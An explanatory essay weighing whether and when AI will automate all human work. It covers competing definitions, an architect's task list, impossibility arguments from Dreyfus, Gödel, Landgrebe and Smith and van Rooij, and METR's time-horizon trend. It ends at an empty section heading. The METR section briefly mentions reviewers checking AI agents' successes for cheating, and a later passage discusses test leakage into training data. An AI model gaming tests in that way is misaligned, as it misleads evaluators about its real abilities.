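# Will AI automate all human work? How to weigh AI's weaknesses in forecasts

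## What would it mean for AI to automate human labour in general?

Automation means using machines for work that people would otherwise do. It has usually happened one task at a time. Power looms took over weaving, and spreadsheets took over much of a bookkeeper's arithmetic, while people moved to other tasks or trades. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether automation could become general, because a single kind of system can now write software, draft a contract and read a set of building plans. General automation of labour means that machines could do all or nearly all paid human work, at acceptable quality and competitive cost, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

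Forecasts of when AI will automate human labour in general range from a few years away to never. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), traces part of the disagreement to definitions, because forecasters use the same words for different events. The rest is real disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

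Most of the systems at issue are large language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing and code. Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks, whose results someone can test quickly and easily, for instance by running the code or verifying the proof. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of interviews with experts, that such checks give researchers a robust reward signal.

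A language model alone only produces output. To do a job it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and checks. A model that acts over many steps with such tools is an agent. *ARCHER* (2026), a system for checking digital building models against regulations, uses a typical arrangement in which one agent plans, another writes a compliance-checking program, and a third evaluates the program. The loop runs for up to thirty rounds, with at most two changes of plan. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on architectural and engineering drawings and found tools and scaffold designs that improved results across models. A failure on a test is therefore a result of both the model and its scaffold, and changing either may fix it.

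### Four claims in one sentence

"AI will automate architecture" can mean that AI can do an architect's work, that it can do the work at a competitive cost, that architectural practices use it for the work, or that architects lose their jobs. People easily move from the first meaning to the last. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a paper on how organisations divide tasks between staff and AI, separates the steps in between. An occupation's exposure, a rating of how far AI could speed up or take over its tasks, does not establish that a firm will adopt AI, that it will hand over a particular task, or that anyone will lose a job.

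Even the claim about capability is vague unless it specifies how good the work must be. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They project that, if recent trends persist, leading models will complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. Success here means "minimally sufficient quality", and most clients want better than that from an architect, for example. The claim also depends on whom the AI has to match. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that the usual definitions of human-level AI fit a comparison with the best human at a task, a randomly chosen human, or the average of all humans.

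The cost of AI became a concern for businesses in 2026. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". By October, the business debate had moved from whether AI works to whether companies can sustain the spending, according to *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026). These reports don't show that AI costs more than people for the same work. Catanzaro's team does deep-learning research, which presumably needs a lot of computing anyway, and an engineer whose AI bill exceeds his salary may be getting several engineers' output for it. A useful comparison would be based on the cost of a finished task, including supervision and fixing errors.

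Some evidence suggests that price matters little when firms choose which tasks to automate. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the developer of the Claude models, found that tasks typical of computing and mathematical occupations were the most common use, even though they cost businesses over 50% more than sales tasks. But such data would include few of the tasks that firms had already judged too expensive to automate.

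Use of AI tends to lag behind its capabilities. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) cites Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that people use language models for a much smaller part of each occupation's work than estimates of AI's capabilities would suggest, and that this is true even of highly exposed occupations. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, lists some of the reasons: complementary investments, available data, governance rules, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance. Electrification is the usual precedent for this lag. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. They also warn against relying on this comparison, since software spreads over existing networks and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

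The lag has almost disappeared inside the AI companies. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI was still using human labour, so heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily mean that people lose their jobs.

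British architecture, a more ordinary trade, shows the same gap. In a survey by the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA), the share of practices using AI rose from 59% in 2025 to 74% in 2026, and three quarters of respondents reported better productivity. Yet the Construction Industry Council's notice *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) reports no clear evidence so far that AI has led to staff cuts across the sector, though most practices expect them.

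AI can also cause job losses before it is able to do everything a person can. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a machine that understands much less than a person may still replace them because it is cheap and can handle a large volume of work. A design practice whose software produces most of its drawings might hire fewer juniors long before any software could run a project.

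### The main definitions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, defines two of the most cited milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) applies the same test to every occupation. AISI tracks progress towards systems "capable of automating most cognitive labour", which it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's shorthand. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, gives the most exact wording.

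| Milestone | Work covered | Standard | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Below human labour | Included |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Below human labour | Included |
| AISI's AGI | "Most cognitive labour" | Not fixed | Not fixed | Left out |
| OpenAI's AGI | "Most economically valuable work" | Better than humans | Not fixed | Unclear |
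| The expert panel's AGI | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times human labour | Left out |

HLMI and FAOL concern only capability and cost. Survey respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. FAOL requires only that the machines "could be built", though Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe it as requiring "economic deployment". Respondents put FAOL almost seventy years later than HLMI, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but among their guesses are that respondents read adoption into the question about occupations, or that they pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when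 they thought of tasks.

HLMI has also changed meaning between surveys. In a 2019 survey, whose text appears in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for human-level machine intelligence, which required machines to beat the median paid worker at over 90% of the tasks in O*NET, the US database of occupations. That is a much lower threshold than every task, so anyone comparing forecasts across the two surveys has to account for the difference.

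Under the expert panel's definition, an AI system can cost up to five times the human wage and still count as AGI. The median architect in the United States earned $46.49 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so an AI architect could cost about $232 an hour. Few practices would pay that for work of ordinary quality at ordinary speed, so the panel's AGI could arrive without general automation of labour, even for desk work. AISI similarly says of its own milestone that the technical capability may exist a considerable time before widespread automation.

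Some definitions of AGI are not about work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person. It leaves out motor skills, touch and specialised professional know-how, and states that its measure does not directly predict automation. An announcement that AGI has arrived could therefore be correct by one definition and still leave the effect on jobs unclear.

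Physical work is the largest omission. The panel's AGI and AISI's could both exist in a world where people still wired every house and cleaned every hospital. Only HLMI and FAOL clearly include such work. General automation of labour covers nearly all paid work, including physical work.

### One job, taken apart

The US government's entry for architects, O*NET OnLine's *Architects, Except Landscape and Naval*, lists 25 tasks. On a rough sorting, sixteen produce a document, a model or a calculation, such as scale drawings, layouts, contract documents, feasibility studies and estimates of energy savings. Six mainly involve dealing with other people, such as finding out what a client needs, directing technicians or administering the construction contract. The remaining three take the architect out of the office to inspect a proposed site, examine the condition of existing structures, and check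 during construction that the builders are following the plans.

Suppose an AI system could do all sixteen desk tasks to a professional standard. Its task coverage, the share of human work that it can complete to that standard, would be 64% by this count, though a count by hours or wages would give a different figure. The system could do most of an architect's tasks, but a client who hired it alone would not get a building, because nobody would have inspected the ground or noticed that the contractor had put a wall in the wrong place. Architects spend much of their time in offices, so site visits may take up few of their hours. Even so, site visits may be what economists would call a bottleneck, a task that AI cannot do and without which the rest of the work yields little.

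The expert panel's stricter test allows the same problem. Of the 25 tasks, 22 are non-physical, and if each counts equally, an AI has to outperform a very good architect on 20 of them. It could fail at consulting clients and administering contracts, make no site visits, and still pass the test for architects.

A list of tasks can also miss part of the job. Every American state requires architects to hold a licence, and according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, licensed architects correct and finalise the documents that interns produce, then sign and seal them. Signing and sealing takes only a moment but makes a person answerable for the building, and it is not among the 25 tasks. The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada says in its statement on AI that the technology may assist but does not replace the architect's duty of care or accountability. Whether this counts against automation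 depends on the definition. Respondents to the 2019 survey were told to disregard tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, so under that definition a machine could match architects completely even in a country where only people may seal a drawing.

The Bureau expects the time that software saves on drawings to let architects be more involved in the building process, and it projects that the number of US architects will grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034. But it last revised the page with these forecasts in August 2025, before a year of rapid progress in AI.

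### Three positions

Some people believe that AI will never automate human labour in general, because some paid work depends on something machines will always lack. In the RIBA survey, 77% of respondents agreed that AI can never replace human creativity. A single lasting exception would disprove the claim that machines will do *all* work, but to disprove the claim that they will do nearly all of it, the exceptions would have to employ many people or be essential to much other work.

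The opposite position is that it will happen within a few years. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI laboratories, put AGI one to four years away. By most of the definitions above, AGI would still leave physical work to humans. Anyone who forecasts general automation on that schedule must therefore also expect capable robots by then, or have a reason to think that AI would quickly produce them.

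An intermediate view is that the answer depends on how much work AI already covers and on what remains. A coverage figure of 90% means little unless we know what the other 10% is, since it could be small jobs that a few people could handle, or it could be the site visit. A weakness that shrinks with each new model should also delay a forecast less than a persistent weakness, meaning a shortfall against human workers that remains through several generations of models while their other abilities improve.

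## Is there good reason to think AI will never do all human work?

Philosophers and scientists who argue that AI will never do all human work have mostly tried to identify an ability that machines can't have. They have done much less to show that paid work depends on it. Several of the best-known arguments are about minds, and could be correct even if machines did all accounting work.

### Skill that nobody can write down

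When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, researchers were trying to build intelligence out of facts and rules. His mature argument, in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus 1992), is that everyday competence is mostly know-how, a practised ability to deal with things and people, and that nobody can turn know-how into facts and rules. He concludes that a computer running on facts and rules will lack common sense, however many facts its programmers add.

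Dreyfus supports the claim about know-how with his brother Stuart's account of how people learn a skill. A beginner at chess follows strict rules about simple features such as the balance of material. A more experienced player notices a weakness on the king's side, and a grandmaster sees the right move almost at once. Dreyfus finds no reason to think the beginner's rules are still at work in the grandmaster, just as nobody thinks a cyclist who learned with training wheels now rides on invisible ones.

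The economist David Autor applied a similar idea to jobs in 2014 and called it Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell. If workers can't state the rules they follow, programmers can't write those rules into software.

Dreyfus admitted that nobody had proved this kind of AI impossible. The AI researcher Seymour Papert complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. The more damaging reply is that computers don't need anyone to write the rules. The designer of a neural network supplies examples, and training adjusts the network's parameters until it maps situations to suitable responses. Dreyfus himself welcomed neural networks as a more plausible model of skill. His argument explains well why AI built on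 hand-written rules failed, but today's language models are trained neural networks.

The same reply applies to manual skill. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) gives the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in an old Chinese story, whose knife work no list of if-then rules could cover. Robots have made their real advances in dexterity through trial and error and imitation. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can even have tacit knowledge in a strict philosophical sense, although Davies, the philosopher who set the conditions for it, thought neural networks could not meet them.

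Some of Dreyfus's successors think his critique still holds. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that language models appear to pick out the relevant parts of a context, but objects that they calculate relevance without caring about it. This may be true, and caring may matter in a friend, but a program that finds a missing fire door on a drawing is useful to an architect whether or not it cares.

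### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, can prove every truth of arithmetic. For a system F, he showed how to construct a sentence, G(F), which in effect states that F does not prove it. If F is consistent, it doesn't prove G(F), so G(F) is true. A person who follows this reasoning seems to know a truth that F can't prove. From this, the philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that minds cannot be explained as machines.

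The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a version of his own. In outline, following the summary in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, meaning that I never prove anything false. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that G(F′) is true.
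4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. So I know something that F′ cannot prove, and F did not capture my reasoning after all.

The problem is step 2. F can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, so a person does better than F only by knowing that F is consistent. People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, so they are badly placed to know this about themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists consistency first among the objections. It also includes the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's objection that a person might be a machine but be unable to find out which one, and so be unable to write down their own Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't prove that other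 people's minds are of a higher kind than his.

Penrose designed a newer version of his argument to avoid the standard objections. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that it seems to rely on an unrestricted notion of truth, which would make its premises inconsistent.

Even a sound version of the Gödel argument would undermine few forecasts about work, because no one's job is to prove the Gödel sentence of their own mind. The theorem also limits only systems that never contradict themselves, and language models contradict themselves fairly often, as people do. Mathematics is the occupation closest to the argument, and AI has recently been more successful there than in almost any other field.

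### Systems too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument of their earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings. Complex systems, in the technical sense Landgrebe and Smith use, evolve, depend on context and never settle into a stable range of states. Computers can only run mathematical models, and mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no computer will ever reproduce what human intelligence does.

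The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss multiply a single player's wealth by 0.9, or about 0.949 per round (√0.9), so almost every player goes broke even though the average grows.

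Machine learning depends on such averages. Training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples, and theory guarantees similar results on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never provides such a fixed distribution, so excellent test results guarantee nothing about what a model will do next.

That much may be right, but AI could still succeed without a guarantee. An architect who learned from past buildings has no proof that her next client will resemble the earlier ones, and she usually copes. Rapaport (2023) similarly argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no possible mathematics could model a complex system well enough, but they only support the claim that no *known* mathematics can. He contrasts this with the halting problem, where there is a proof that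 no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Their book has no comparable proof and relies partly on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman, who ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics.

Rapaport's other objection bears more directly on work. Landgrebe and Smith ask for something close to a perfect emulation of human intelligence, and jobs don't require one. They hold that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, while Rapaport would accept fewer serious accidents than human drivers have. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), an earlier reply to a critic, compares a machine's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather. The comparison supports their opponents' case, because airlines and farmers rely on forecasts every day.

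### A proof about learning from data

Landgrebe and Smith lack a mathematical proof, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist in principle, but they argue that no one can find such a program in a feasible amount of time by learning from data.

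The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. If people might respond to a situation in |B_s| of |B| possible ways, a random guess is human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia only has to find, with some reasonable probability, a program that beats this by a small margin, which may shrink as situations become more complex, though not too quickly.

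The proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which an earlier result had shown to be intractable, meaning that the computation needed to solve it becomes astronomical as the problem grows. The solver receives pairs of data, is promised that one of two things is true, and must work out which: either some small, efficient program predicts the second item of each pair perfectly from the first, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the pairs several times and test the resulting programs on fresh pairs. If one of them beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, there almost certainly isn't one. Ingenia's method would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so the method can't exist.

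Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in what the proof assumes about the data. The pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including cryptographic patterns that no learner could detect. Human behaviour is far more orderly. A record of chess games, for example, reflects the rules of chess. So van Rooij and colleagues' proof that no method can learn *every* pattern doesn't establish what they needed to show, which is that no method can learn the patterns in human behaviour.

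Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with a different task. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, the same proof would make that task intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. They succeeded partly because of inductive bias, a built-in tendency that makes a learner good at certain patterns, in this case those of natural images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

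The low target also creates a problem for the theorem, because language models already predict what people write next far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that AI looks human-like only in lenient tests and that rigorous ones reveal errors in a vast number of situations. But a system can make many errors and still do slightly better than chance, and if the theorem applied to real human data, it would rule out even that at realistic levels of complexity.

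Finally, the theorem is about behaving as people do, but employers mostly pay for results. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards code that runs, whether or not a person would have written it that way. In an article from Radboud University, van Rooij and Guest also call it a fallacy to think that cognitive science can be automated. The dangers Guest lists, such as researchers losing their skills and getting stuck in existing theories, are reasons not to hand the work to AI, but they don't show that AI could never do it.

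### Work without understanding

The most famous argument against thinking machines has little bearing on whether AI can do human work. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to send back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that a program could answer perfectly and still understand nothing.

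Philosophers still argue over whether Searle was right, but in his Chinese room story the room's answers are good by assumption. A company that used the room to answer its Chinese letters could dismiss its translators. The argument affects employment only where customers pay for understanding itself, as some therapy clients may.

### The brain as an existence proof

A common reply to all these arguments is that the human brain is a physical object that already does every kind of human work, on roughly 20 watts. Searle accepted this premise, and Rapaport quotes him as writing that our bodies with our brains are machines.

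But the reply still has to show that a computer can do what a brain does. Its strongest form relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, answer that the principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the exact equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and their environment, and that nobody can obtain these.

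Modeling a brain mathematically is difficult, and that would be decisive if the only way to automate all human work were to copy a brain particle by particle. But natural selection produced brains by retaining variations that worked, and training a neural network similarly retains changes to the parameters that improve the results. Neither process needs anyone to write down the equations of a mind first.

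The brain's existence does not prove that engineers will find a suitable design, or that the resulting machine will be cheap enough to compete with wages. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. Still, "never" is a very strong claim, and its defenders have to explain why brains can do something that no artefact ever will. Landgrebe and Smith write that intelligence is the ability to respond adequately to unfamiliar situations without any preparation, and that the brain has this ability. This describes what a machine would have to do, but gives no separate reason to think that only organisms can do it.

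### Weaker claims than "never"

Many prominent sceptics make a narrower claim, that AI will not do all human work with present methods. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that systems trained mainly on text lack a model of the physical world and that AI needs designs that learn one from video and other sensory data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data, and wants to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning, including some of the older methods that Dreyfus blamed for AI's failure.

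This position has had wide support among researchers. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in 2025, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, which the report doesn't formally define. This doesn't show that most experts think AGI is far away, though people often cite it that way, because someone could agree with the 76% and still expect a new method next year.

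"Current approaches" have also changed since then. Besides building larger versions of the models of 2024, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning and given models tools, including programming languages and proof checkers, which supply some of the symbolic reasoning that Marcus asked for. If a series of such additions leads to general automation, LeCun and Marcus could reasonably say they were right about the old methods, but the effect on jobs would be much the same.

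"Not by 2030" is an even weaker claim. It is about speed, so people can hold it while expecting machines to do all human work eventually. Evidence of slow progress supports it, whereas an argument that a task is impossible in principle would support all three claims. Sceptics often present the two together, which makes "never" look better supported than it is.

### What happened when people said AI could not do something

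Some of these claims are specific enough to test. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI is impossible because there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and so no program can emulate it. They did expect dialogue systems to be useful within limits. Since then, language models have learned to hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that this still falls short of true human dialogue, but they would need a much stricter standard than most customers apply.

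Dreyfus's experience with chess shows how easily people mistake a claim about what AI can't do yet for a claim about what it will never do. In 1965 he pointed out that no computer could yet play a decent game. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him, and his critics celebrated. He protested that he had never said computers couldn't *learn* to play well, and he was right, since he had only described the programs of the day. The optimists did worse. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

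AI has improved much faster on recent tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues, in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with the help of tools. Comparing the two scores slightly overstates progress, because tools help and because the exam's makers had screened out questions that the models of the time could answer, which partly explains the very low first score. Even so, the exam was meant to test the limits of human knowledge, and a model answered most of it correctly in under two years.

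In 2025, sceptics often cited the ARC-AGI puzzles as a simple test that AI still couldn't pass. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids that change according to a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Most people find them easy. Models had nearly solved the original set by early 2025, but on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored about 4% and many older models scored at or near zero. That December, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model had solved just over half of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

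Landgrebe and Smith distrust this sort of evidence, with some reason. Test questions leak into training data, and developers tune their models to popular tests. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them and signs that models had seen some solutions before. But errors in a test can also lower scores, and some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence without showing that it is impossible.

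Open problems in mathematics avoid most of these difficulties, since nobody can leak an answer that doesn't exist yet. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Computer searches for counterexamples don't explain the increase. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

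The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which mathematicians proved with AI in November 2026. That month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. The result implies that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity that looks almost identical to the easily computed determinant. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A day after the first of these proofs, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls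 the two big open problems in optimisation.

These results are strong evidence against one argument that AI is limited in principle. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that complexity theory accurately measures how hard it is to discover proofs, and that by this measure the problem is about as hard as it could be. But the measure covers every statement that a formal system can express. Mathematicians work on a tiny and unusual selection of those statements, and AI evidently can too. The argument has the same gap that Guerzhoy found in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, because a problem can be intractable in general even when the cases people care about are manageable.

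The results also contradict a prediction that Landgrebe and Smith made weeks earlier, in October 2026. They expected tests with new, well-guarded material to show that machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training data, and a proof of a previously unproved conjecture is such a sequence. But their central claim is about open-ended surroundings, and they could fairly reply that mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules.

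Their reply points to a bias in the whole record. Claims that AI can't do something get refuted when a test can give a clear answer quickly, and developers can use the same kind of test to train the next model. So the record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says AI will never do some checkable task, but it is weaker evidence about work whose quality takes years to show. No comparable test exists for running an architectural practice, and one set up today would give no results until the buildings were finished.

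## Is there good reason to expect it within a few years?

People who expect AI to automate labour in general within a few years mostly rely on two kinds of evidence. AI models can complete much longer software tasks than they could a year ago, and AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI. Both claims are well supported, but there is much less evidence that automating AI research will lead to automating architecture, nursing and all other paid work.

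### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. The length refers to the person's working time, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts distort less than the ordinary one. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic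 curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

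The same curve also gives horizons for higher success rates. If β is 0.6, for example, the model's 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about two hundred times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR reports 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks to measure.

A 50% success rate can still be useful to an employer, because the failures are not spread evenly across tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks it reliably completes can hand those over. Requiring a higher success rate may also only delay automation, because 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. With β at 0.6, the 80% horizon reaches any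 given length 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does.

### Extending the trend

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder checkable tasks. METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year.

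A work-month of 167 hours is about 6.2 times the present horizon. Models would reach it after log₂ 6.2 ≈ 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months, around September 2027. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the present horizon, so it would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, and come in autumn 2028. At METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach a work-month in about 18 months, in mid-2028, and a work-year in about 43 months, in mid-2030.

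Errors in measuring today's horizon have little effect on these dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress on the present trend. The doubling time matters much more, and it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which is a possible source of bias.

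Whether the trend will continue is less certain. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's January 2026 data, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of developers' computing spending. Companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning several times in a year while it was a small part of the budget, but they can't keep doing that once it is a large part. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

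Equal steps on METR's scale may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed that easy range by early 2025, so it doesn't explain the growth in their time horizons since then. But nobody knows whether going from a work-month to a work-year will be easy or hard.

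Few tests have covered very long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). The next month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it needed harder tasks.

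It is also unclear how long a horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has used METR's trend to predict when AI could replace a leading AI company's software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. By August, the three forecasters thought it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to AI replacing those engineers, and they had started to prefer other methods (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). So the date at which the trend reaches a work-year is not a forecast of when AI will replace programmers or other workers.

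### Clean tasks and messy jobs

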